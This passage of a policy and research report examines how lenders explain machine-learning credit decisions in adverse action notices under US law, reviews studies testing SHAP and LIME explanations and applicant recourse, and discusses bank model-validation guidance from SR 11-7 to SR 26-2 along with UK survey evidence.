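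That gives lenders a reasonable argument that Shapley values extend methods the commentary already accepts. But the commentary does not mention Shapley values, and "substantially similar" is hard to apply to a neural network, which has no table of points to compare the results with. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a factsheet from the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, addresses this by discussing how lenders can validate a given explanation technique for the context in which they use it. Checking a technique takes more skilled work than running it, and a vendor may find the checking easier to charge for.

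### From Shapley values to reason codes

A list of Shapley values is not yet a notice. The lender first removes the inputs that helped the applicant. It then matches each remaining input to a reason code, adds together the values that share a code, ranks the codes by their totals and prints the highest few. Here is an applicant whose predicted risk is 12 percentage points above the baseline:

| Model input | Effect on predicted risk, percentage points | Reason code |
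|---|---|---|
| Card balances as a share of limits | +6 | Credit utilization |
| Late payments in the past year | +4 | Payment history |
| Late payments in the year before | +3 | Payment history |
| Age of oldest account | +2 | Length of credit history |
| Income | −3 | None |

The notice would list payment history first, with a total of 7, then utilization and length of history. If the lender had ranked the inputs before combining them, utilization would have come first. Combining inputs usually makes the notice clearer, because otherwise four inputs about late payments could fill all four lines. But a lender can also combine inputs to change which reasons rank highest, or use a category broad enough to hide almost any specific reason.

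Regulation B limits this somewhat. Under its Appendix C, which contains sample notices, a lender that treats bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should disclose them separately, according to the copy published by CustomsMobile. It is less clear how that applies to a model with 500 inputs, many of them nearly identical. A lender can't sensibly disclose each one separately, so someone has to decide which differences matter to an applicant.

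The baseline matters as much for Shapley values as it does for a points table. In the two-input example, suppose the lender changes the baseline to someone with the same high utilization as the applicant but no late payments. The model predicts 16% for that person, which leaves 14 percentage points to explain. Late payments get all 14 and utilization gets zero, so utilization would disappear from the notice even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. A lender that mostly serves people with high card balances could choose such a baseline unintentionally by using its own customers' average.

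Inputs that rise and fall together cause a harder problem. Suppose a model uses utilization and ignores the total card balance, but the two always move together among the lender's applicants. High utilization raises the predicted risk from 10% to 20%. One version of the Shapley calculation fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones, so it attributes all 10 percentage points to utilization. Another version infers missing inputs from the known ones. Since utilization can be inferred from the balance, it attributes 5 points to each.

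The lender could end up telling the applicant that the card balance was a reason for the denial, even though the model never used it. That would conflict with the commentary, which allows only factors that the system scored. Filling in inputs independently avoids this mistake, but in a model that uses both inputs it creates implausible applicants, such as someone with an enormous card balance and almost no utilization. The training data would contain few or no such people, so the model's predictions for them may be poor. The Shapley values depend on those predictions.

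Finally, the lender has to put the reasons into words. Appendix C includes a checklist of common reasons, but ticking the closest one is not enough if it isn't the factor the lender used. In an example reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that considers references only from banks should write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". The broader wording might lead an applicant with excellent references from a finance company to send the lender more of them.

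So two lenders could use the same model, refuse the same applicant and give different reasons, and both could defend what they wrote. The law prohibits false or vague reasons, but it doesn't require lenders to find the most informative true one. A vendor with a better method would have to persuade lenders to pay for it even though their existing notices may already comply with the law.

### The CFPB's circulars on AI

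The CFPB addressed AI in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. Under Circular 2022-03, lenders whose models were hard to interpret could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their technology was "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new" (quoted in CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning*, 2022).

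Reactions differed on how much work the circular would create for lenders. *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* (2022), a briefing by the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, concluded that lenders had to work out how to issue proper notices as quickly as possible and fix any opacity that prevented it. Elizabeth Sullivan of the Credit Union National Association, a trade group, told CU Times that the circular contained no new interpretation of Regulation B and that few credit unions relied exclusively on the complex algorithms it addressed. She expected little effect. Her reading of the law seems right, since the commentary already required lenders to give accurate reasons whatever scoring system they used. The consultancy had a stronger case about lenders that had bought a complex model without considering notices, but neither source gives evidence of how many had done so.

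In 2023 the CFPB addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist of sample reasons even when these did not accurately or specifically identify the real ones (*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03*, 2024). They could not, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The listed reasons were sufficient only if they were specific and were the principal reasons for the decision.

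The circular was a response to concern about algorithms that use data lenders would not normally find in a credit file or an application, including data from consumer surveillance. The CFPB (2023) warned that some of this data may have no intuitive connection with repayment. If a model lowers an applicant's score because of the shops where they use a card, the checklist has no suitable phrase and the lender has to write one. This basic rule, too, is older than the circular, since under Appendix C lenders already could not tick the closest reason when none fit.

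Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents it withdrew on May 12, 2025. According to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the agency withdrew 67 documents in all and described the withdrawal as not necessarily final while it continued to review them. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's notice that, in the meantime, the guidance "should not be enforced or otherwise relied upon" by the agency.

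Lenders still had the duty after the withdrawal, because the circulars had not created it. Circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The withdrawal did remove the agency's clearest statement that using a complex model does not excuse a lender from the duty, and lenders could reasonably take it as a sign that the CFPB was less interested in the subject. But state attorneys general and the bank regulators also enforce federal consumer finance law.

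The CFPB probably has not reversed course since, although one trade article suggests it has. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of May 5, 2026, which held lenders with machine-learning models fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. No such circular appeared on the CFPB's *Recent updates* page or among its newsroom announcements in early December 2026. Its supposed contents closely match those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which was also issued in May, so Liput most likely got the year wrong. His advice to lenders still describes the regulation accurately, but they shouldn't cite the circular as current policy.

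### The duty after the 2026 rule

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, revises Regulation B's sections on discouraging applicants, evaluating applications, special credit programs for disadvantaged groups and lenders' tests of their own compliance. It does not change section 1002.9, and under its revised commentary, lenders must still give the notice required by that section to someone who doesn't qualify for a special program. The rule took effect on July 21, and in August the commentary on reasons still included both points-table comparisons.

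The most important change concerns disparate impact, which makes lenders liable for policies that look neutral but burden a protected group more than others without adequate justification. Lenders had faced this liability under Regulation B since the 1970s. Under the new rule, a lender that uses a neutral factor breaks the law only if it designs or applies the factor as a proxy, intending to treat people differently.

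This does not change the applicant's notice, but it weakens another reason to examine a model. A lender that could be liable for an unintended disparity needs to know which inputs cause it and whether a fairer model would predict defaults just as well. Without that liability, the lender can send accurate reason codes to every refused applicant without checking whether those reasons fall mostly on one group. Mortgage lenders still have reason to check, because the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

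Plaintiffs in two lawsuits are trying to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the statistical consultancy BLDS and SolasAI, which sells software for finding discrimination in models, are among those who filed the first suit in Washington in May. BLDS and SolasAI also have a commercial interest in the outcome, since lenders that no longer fear disparate-impact claims have less need of their services. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston's federal district court on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

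Bank regulators have also kept the duty in place without adding to it. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports the agency's position that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though AI's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The framework sets no enforceable standards. Earlier that year, the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models as part of a wider revision of its guidance on bank models.

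Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objects that the framework does nothing about models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Regulation B already nearly guarantees the explanation. Audits would be a bigger change, because section 1002.9 doesn't require lenders to have an outsider check that the reasons in their notices are the ones their models used.

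## Whether the stated reasons are accurate and useful to borrowers

Lenders rarely publish their models, so the best evidence on whether their stated reasons are accurate comes from researchers who built their own lending models and tested explanation software on them.

### Testing the tools on 3,000 refused applicants

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school, is the main public test of commercial explainability tools. The team trained credit card models on credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and sampled 3,000 applicants whom one model rated more than 10% likely to default. They asked vendors to name the four inputs that did most to cause each refusal. Five companies answered, and the researchers also tested four versions of free, open-source tools.

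Six of the nine entries used SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values. The other three used LIME, which makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simpler model to the results. The simpler model's weights serve as the explanation.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a refusal when a model has hundreds of inputs, so the researchers tested indirectly whether the stated reasons were accurate. They first looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of these applicants too. The researchers then changed the four inputs, in the refused person's favor where possible, and counted how many refusals became approvals. For comparison, they ran both tests on randomly chosen inputs.

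| How the four inputs were chosen | Complex models: lookalikes approved | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised risk most | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP found inputs that mattered, while LIME did little better than chance. LIME did much better on logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted inputs much like a points table. That may be because LIME's own approximation is also a weighted sum.

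Small choices in how SHAP was used also affected the results. Two of the six SHAP entries ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, so they could list something that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. For these two entries, 15% to 24% of lookalikes were approved on complex models. A lender with good software could make this mistake and never realize it, because the resulting notice would look normal.

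Changing the four inputs identified by even the best tool reversed only 15% of refusals by the complex models. Many applicants were far above the risk limit, and each of several hundred inputs had only a small effect. A notice can therefore list four real causes of a refusal and still leave out most of what caused it.

The credit bureau made the researchers hide some of the inputs' names, so nobody could turn the results into reason codes. The test therefore covers the feature attributions a lender would use to write a notice, not the notice itself. It is also old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the products vendors sold in 2025 or 2026, so its figures are a poor guide to any current product. SHAP's advantage over LIME on complex models is more likely to have lasted, since it probably comes from how the two methods work.

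### Choosing between defensible answers

Two tools can pass these tests and still give an applicant different reasons. On the complex models, two SHAP entries had an average of only 1.3 of the four inputs in common, compared with 2.4 on logistic regression. Most of the disagreement among the better tools disappeared when Blattner and colleagues grouped similar inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Lenders usually group inputs anyway when they assign reason codes, so their notices probably differ less than the raw lists.

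Grouping doesn't help when people disagree about what makes an explanation faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One such measure is sufficiency, which is how much of the model's output remains when the model sees only the cited factors, and another is comprehensiveness, which is how far the output falls when those factors are removed.

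Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. An applicant with high card balances, late payments and a short credit history has a predicted risk of 30%, compared with 10% for a baseline applicant:

| Factor cited | Risk with only this factor | Risk without this factor |
|---|---|---|
| High card balances | 20% | 28% |
| Late payments | 14% | 21% |

Sufficiency, which measures each factor on its own, ranks card balances higher because they raise the risk more by themselves. Comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing a factor, ranks late payments higher because they raise the risk a lot when combined with a short history. Late payments are the more useful reason to give this applicant, who would have been approved with a clean payment record but not with low balances. Regulation B doesn't specify which measure the lender should use.

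Shanklin and colleagues also examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons, which ranks possible notices by the average Shapley value of the factors they list. They concluded that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. As with a points table, the leading reason can also depend on which applicants are used for comparison. In one case in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), it became revolving credit, such as card debt, when the comparison was with approved applicants who had more similar delinquency histories.

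A lender that prefers a particular explanation can therefore probably find a respectable method that produces it. Lenders may well have such preferences, since Blattner and colleagues report that broad reason codes let them reduce regulatory uncertainty and avoid revealing how they judge applicants. In its now withdrawn 2023 circular, the CFPB gave the example of a model that rejects an applicant because of their profession. A notice that said "insufficient projected income" would sound reasonable but hide the real reason. None of these researchers caught a lender choosing an explanation because it was convenient, but an examiner who saw only the finished notices would be unlikely to detect it.

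### Reasons without a remedy

An applicant has recourse if they can get a different decision by changing something about their circumstances. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often standard explanations point to such a change. Their score for an input is the share of feasible changes to that input alone that would lead to approval:

μ<sub>j</sub>(x) = Pr(the model approves x + a | a is a feasible change to input j)

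In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her if she had two loans or none, but not if she had one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it.

The researchers trained models on three public lending datasets and wrote a mock notice for everyone the models refused, listing the four inputs with the highest SHAP values. These are the results for logistic regression, as shares of refused applicants:

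| Dataset | One change could work | Only several changes together could work | Nothing could work | SHAP notice names an input that could work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (FICO) | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 53.2% |

In the home equity data, SHAP named a workable input for only about 55% of the people who had one. Across all notices, SHAP named a workable input in 22.7% and LIME in 7.3%. Removing inputs that nobody can change, such as age, before choosing the top four raised SHAP's figure to 29.7%. But an input can still contribute a lot to a refusal even when changing it would not reverse the decision.

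These figures overstate how useful the notices are because they count any change that is possible in principle, however hard it would be for the applicant. Notices also leave out how much to change and in which direction. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with exact amounts, a more complex model would have approved one applicant if credit utilization fell from 99% to 66%, but not if it fell to 55%. It would have approved another, with a monthly income of 4,100, only if that income fell by at least 581. Fewer than 7% of explanations named even one input that reliably led to approval when changed in the direction most people would expect. A lender can prevent such reversals by constraining the model so that higher income never counts against an applicant.

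Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people whom no change could help and alerting developers or regulators instead. A lender that did this would break Regulation B under current US law. It would also remove one of the notice's clearest benefits, which is helping people spot errors. Someone refused because of a bankruptcy can't undo it, but if the bankruptcy belongs to a stranger with the same name, the notice shows them what to dispute. Recourse figures don't count this benefit.

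The difference between accuracy and usefulness is clearest when a refusal has several causes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested 20 language models' explanations of denied requests. It scored how well an explanation's faithfulness predicted whether it would help the person succeed, with 1 being perfect prediction and 0.5 no better than chance. When a denial had a single reason, the score for small open models was 0.93. When there were several reasons, the score across all 20 models was 0.49. The study did not test lenders' notices, but the same logic applies to them. If an applicant has both too little income and too many late payments, a notice that cites only income is accurate, but raising their income won't be enough to get the loan.

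In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that both types of explanation are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook. A counterfactual explanation is more precise than a principal reason. It can specify, for example, that $5,000 more in income would have led to approval. But both highlight a few factors and leave out the rest.

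Advice about what an applicant could change to get approved assumes that they can change one input without affecting others. But an applicant who takes a better-paid job also resets their length of employment, which may lower their score. The advice also assumes that software can compare the difficulty of different changes by looking at how much each input varies in the training data. Those data can't show whether a particular person would find it easier to earn $5,000 more or to pay off a card. Finally, the advice assumes that the model will stay the same while the applicant follows it, and that the change won't hurt them in other parts of their life. The lender decides how to handle these assumptions, which gives it considerable power over what applicants learn.

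Cheon and colleagues' score partly answers the first objection because it can account for inputs that change together, but the lender may be using a different model next year. The critique is stronger against notices as advice than as a way to catch mistakes, since an applicant can dispute a false record without knowing anything about the model.

### Little evidence about borrowers

There is very little evidence on whether borrowers read, understand or act on these notices. Nobody seems to have published a field study that follows refused applicants after they receive one.

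The closest substitutes for direct evidence are small and artificial. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) recruited 103 people through Prolific and asked them questions about a fictional customer's loan refusal. Many of those using the basic version searched the web for answers, which the study allowed. The study measures what people can find out when paid to look, rather than what rejected applicants do with a letter.

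*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the EU's data protection law, and they disagreed about whether a counterfactual explanation gives consumers something to act on. One thought it could please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but found it hard to imagine how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. This seriously weakens the case that notices expose discrimination, because applicants see only their own reasons and can't compare them with anyone else's.

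FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concluded that broader analysis was needed to determine whether notices could be made more useful to consumers. It also warned that more detail could backfire. A borrower who learns that a large mortgage balance made late payments look worse might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

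A lender could test this fairly cheaply by randomly sending refused applicants one of two equally accurate notices, then comparing how many in each group disputed an error, applied again and got approved. But the lender would bear the cost, and much of the benefit could go to applicants who borrow elsewhere.

### Penalties for inaccurate reasons

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included sending inaccurate notices (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state also accused Earnest of failing to test its models for discrimination and of automatically refusing people because of their immigration status. Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement doesn't specify how much of the payment was for the notices.

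The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that Earnest employees who refused an application had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational inputs that the models used, including the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, and employees who couldn't find the real reason picked another one. The document also alleges that Earnest used a model to generate reasons automatically, but that it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the application, without any information about how it had reached that result.

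Better explanation software might have helped with the last problem. The menu needed only someone to compare it with the list of inputs.

The CFPB has also penalized inaccurate reasons. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* (2023) describes a consent order of November 8, 2023, in which the agency alleged that Citibank had failed to give applicants accurate and adequate reasons. The order required Citibank to pay $25.9 million. The agency mainly alleged that the bank had discriminated against credit card applicants it took to be Armenian American, and that the false reasons helped conceal this.

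In both cases the inaccurate reasons accompanied allegations of discrimination, and much of the problem was what employees chose to write. Neither case depended on whether a lender had picked the right method for explaining a complex model. A lender that sends plausible reasons from a poor tool seems to face little risk of a penalty for that alone, so fear of enforcement gives it little reason to pay for a better tool.

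### What lenders buy and what it changes

Many lenders may need to buy almost nothing to produce these reasons. American Banker's *Machine learning*, an opinion article, describes two simple methods that it says most lenders use. With "drop one", the lender removes one input at a time and measures how the score changes. With "impute median", it replaces each input in turn with its median value. A programmer can set up either method fairly quickly, but both can miss important causes. For example, if either of two late-payment records is enough for a refusal, removing one at a time changes nothing, so the method may identify neither as a cause.

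Vendors offer more sophisticated methods. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) promotes Shapley-based methods for producing adverse action reasons and says the company has validated their accuracy. But in the FinRegLab and Stanford test, the free open-source tools did not perform significantly worse than the companies' tools. Few of the companies turned the results into reason codes for their clients, so much of a lender's cost is probably paying its own staff to write and check the codes. There is no good public figure for what lenders spend on this work or pay vendors.

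The duty may have had a larger effect on the models lenders choose. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), based on discussions among large banks, reports that lenders adopted machine learning more slowly for credit decisions than for tasks such as fraud detection. Banks were particularly slow, for regulatory and technical reasons, and had to adjust several processes, including adverse action notices. But Regulation B applies to nonbank lenders too, while federal guidance on managing model risk applies only to banks. If banks are the slower group, bank supervision probably explains more of the delay than the notices do.

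The strongest argument that the duty has improved understanding is that it affects models before anyone receives a notice. Blattner and colleagues describe developers who decide how transparent a model needs to be before they design it. In practice, developers of credit models have to show that each relationship in the model has a sensible connection to default. Some build models that people can read directly, and others force predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) provides simple formulas for models in which only two or three factors interact, which gives lenders another reason to limit complexity. These limits make a model easier for its developers to check, even if borrowers don't read the notices.

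The evidence that notices have led lenders to drop bad variables is weaker. Earnest's use of college default rates shows how this might happen. Massachusetts alleged that the input penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The input was also among those missing from the menu. If employees had needed to tell applicants that their college's default rate counted against them, someone might have questioned it sooner. Earnest removed the input from its refinancing model in 2017, but the settlement doesn't attribute the change to the notices. There also seems to be no public case of a lender finding an error in its model while preparing notices, though lenders have little reason to publicize their errors.

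Knowing which variable causes a problem may not be enough to fix it. In an earlier paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) tested vendors' advice to drop the inputs that contributed most to disparities between groups. Following this advice made the models substantially less accurate and not significantly fairer. Software that automatically searched through many alternative models did better, without first having to explain the original model.

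## What banks pay model validators to establish

Bank supervision probably does more than adverse action notices to make banks cautious about machine learning, and much of that supervision works through the employees and consultants who validate models. Validators are also more promising customers for explanations than refused borrowers, because they are trained to use them and the bank that pays them loses money when a model is wrong.

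### What validators check

For 15 years, US banks organized model validation around the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The regulators wanted models to face "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. They divided validation into a review of the model's design, monitoring while the bank uses it, and outcomes analysis, which compares its forecasts with what happened.

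In the design review, validators read the developers' documentation and examine the evidence for the method and the main variables. They might ask why a credit model uses the age of an applicant's oldest account, or whether the borrowers in the training data resemble the bank's own. They also do sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly and rerunning the model. If an extra $100 of monthly income moves an applicant's predicted risk from 5% to 9%, the model is probably unstable. Changing several inputs together can reveal unexpected interactions between them.

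Monitoring starts when the model goes into use. Validators check that the data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without permission. They benchmark the model against another one, such as a credit bureau's score. They also study overrides, which are cases where employees reject the model's output. If loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model rejected, and these borrowers default less often than the ones it approved, the officers are evidently using information that the model doesn't capture, and the bank should consider rebuilding it.

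The main form of outcomes analysis is back-testing, which compares a model's predictions with what happened in a period that the developers did not use to build it. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% risk of default, about 40 should default. If the model is right and defaults are independent, the number would fall between 28 and 52 about 95% of the time. In a recession, one borrower's default does make another's more likely, so a careful validator would allow a wider range. If 61 default, the validators have to find out whether the model left out an important factor or combined its factors wrongly, or whether the excess was due to chance.

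Sorting the defaults might show that most of the extra ones came from self-employed borrowers. If the model ignores self-employment, the developers can add it. If the model already adds the same amount of risk for every self-employed borrower, they may instead need to make it add risk only for those who also have high debt. The back-test reveals the error, but the validators need an explanation of the model to choose between these repairs.

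| Task | What validators need | What an explanation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the design | Documentation, training data, evidence for each variable | How the model uses each variable |
| Sensitivity analysis | Permission to rerun the model | Little, because the reruns already give a rough explanation |
| Checking data and code | Source data and change logs | Nothing |
| Benchmarking | Both models' outputs | The cause of a disagreement |
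| Reviewing overrides | Records of overrides and later repayments | What the model missed |
| Back-testing | Forecasts and outcomes | The cause of an error |

Validators can do most of these tasks with performance data and turn to explanations when something goes wrong. The design review is the exception, because a model can forecast well for bad reasons, as the pneumonia network did. Similarly, borrowers who ran out of money while house prices were rising could sell their homes and repay their loans, so a mortgage model built in those years might give low income little weight and still pass every back-test until prices fell. The regulators warned in 2011 that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times.

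Performance data can also arrive too late. A bank learns within weeks whether a card payment was fraudulent, but it may wait years to learn whether a mortgage was a mistake. An explanation should therefore be worth more for a mortgage model than for a fraud detector, even if the two are equally complex. This may be one reason lenders, as FinRegLab found, adopted machine learning sooner for fraud detection than for credit decisions.

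### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a much shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The law firm Orrick compares the two in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). These are the changes that matter most for validators:

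| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only "complex" methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them |
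| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |
| Reviews | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Validators' independence | Generally no role in building or using the model | Rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
| Explanation | Developers should explain methods in detail | Interpretability measures are one option |

The 2011 guidance doesn't use the word "explainability", but it required developers to justify their methods and choice of variables, and it required documentation and tests to convey the model's assumptions and limits. A developer could meet these requirements for a points table by describing the table, but a description of how a neural network was trained leaves out most of what a validator would want to know about how the network treats borrowers.

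The 2026 guidance mentions interpretability once. The regulators wrote that evaluating theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They didn't define these measures or set a standard for them. A bank with a complex credit model could therefore study how the model works, or only compare its forecasts with those of another model.

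That choice matters to anyone selling interpretability because benchmarking needs only two sets of outputs, and a bank often has an older model to compare against. Benchmarking is also weaker evidence about the model's reasoning, since two models trained on the same unusual years can agree and both be wrong. The regulators warned in 2011 that a good match could give a bank false comfort, but the 2026 text contains no such warning.

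SR 26-2 is also explicitly unenforceable, and the regulators promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The 2011 text was also formally guidance, but banks treated it as more than that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 text was in effect a rule, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. Orrick reports that the text led banks to spend substantial amounts on regular validation, documentation and organizing their risk departments.

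### Generative AI is outside the guidance

The regulators left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing quickly. Each bank must decide how to control them. The exclusion affects the models that are hardest to explain, including the large language models whose developers hope to sell interpretability to banks. A conventional neural network that scores borrowers is still covered.

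The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the regulators would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds. No such request seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The OCC issued its framework for examiners in November. It mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, and it calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the harm it could do, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. In the agency's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

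Morrison Foerster notes that a bank could consider explainability when it rates a system's risk, along with factors such as whether a decision can be reversed and how sensitive the data are. Explaining a system is therefore only one way to make examiners more comfortable with it. A bank could instead have an employee approve each payment, or limit the amount the system can send. Both are familiar controls, and the bank can test them without understanding the model.

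### No clear sign that banks have cut back

How banks respond to the April change could show why they validate their models. Banks that did it mainly to satisfy examiners now have a reason to employ fewer validators and review models less often, while those that found validation useful should carry on much as before. Nobody seems to have published figures since April on validation staff, budgets or requirements for explanations.

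Orrick's advice to clients suggests where cuts might come first. The firm recommends that banks check whether some tools no longer count as models, consider lighter oversight for less important models and review policies that set a fixed schedule for validation. If banks follow this advice, they could drop some work of little value, such as an annual review of a spreadsheet that adds up branch expenses. But a bank that reviews its models less often will also have fewer occasions to ask how they work.

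The business units that use the models may not object, since the regulators observed in 2011 that users seldom challenge a result that favors them. A manager whose bonus depends on loan volume has little reason to question a model that approves too many people, even if the bank eventually loses money. That leaves senior managers who care about the whole bank to demand validation, and they may find it harder to defend the expense once examiners stop insisting on it.

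There is a little evidence that banks valued validation for its own sake. When regulators issued the 2011 guidance, they wrote that many banks might already follow much of it. But the OCC had published guidance on validation in 2000, so these practices did not develop without supervision.

Examiners have also kept asking about AI, so the change does not closely approximate a world without rules. Regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) names the OCC and the Federal Reserve as the agencies asking. In September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions that examiners may ask about AI, a list of documents they may request, and a way to sort uses by risk. State agencies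 supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and many of these banks are presumably well below the $30 billion threshold.

Timing also complicates the test. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, so some may have cut back before April 2026. Larger banks may need a year or more to rewrite their policies. A researcher could compare banks just above and just below $30 billion in assets over several years, counting their validators and the models those validators reject. If only the smaller banks cut back, the guidance was probably why they had been spending on validation. Job advertisements would give an earlier but rougher indication.

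### What firms say they understand

The best survey evidence on how well financial firms understand their AI comes from the United Kingdom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports its third survey on the subject, run with the Financial Conduct Authority after earlier ones in 2019 and 2022. Of 118 firms, 75% already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. Nearly half of the firms using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. About a third claimed a complete understanding.

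Yet roughly four in five of the firms using AI applied some method of explaining it, most often ranking inputs by importance or computing Shapley values. Using these methods doesn't ensure that a firm understands all its AI, partly because firms also buy models, which they said they understood less well than those they had built themselves. For example, a firm can compute Shapley values for its own credit model and still know little about a chatbot it rents.

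The firms assessed themselves, and nobody tested their answers. A firm might claim complete understanding because it uses only simple models, or because the person filling in the form was overconfident. A firm that reports partial understanding of a neural network may be judging itself more accurately than one that claims complete understanding.

The two regulators repeated the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third-party AI is now in 53% of the systems that matter most to the firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If firms still understand bought models less well than their own, that gap now affects many of their most important systems.

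Validators can also check less when a bank buys its model from a vendor. The US regulators acknowledge in the 2026 guidance that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, though they still expect the bank to understand the model's design. The bank can back-test the model using its outputs alone, but it can't review the design unless the vendor discloses it. European insurers have the same difficulty with the risk models they buy. Buyers could pay extra for a vendor that discloses more, or they could rely on back-tests and accept the risk that future conditions will differ from past ones.

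### Accepting models that nobody can fully explain

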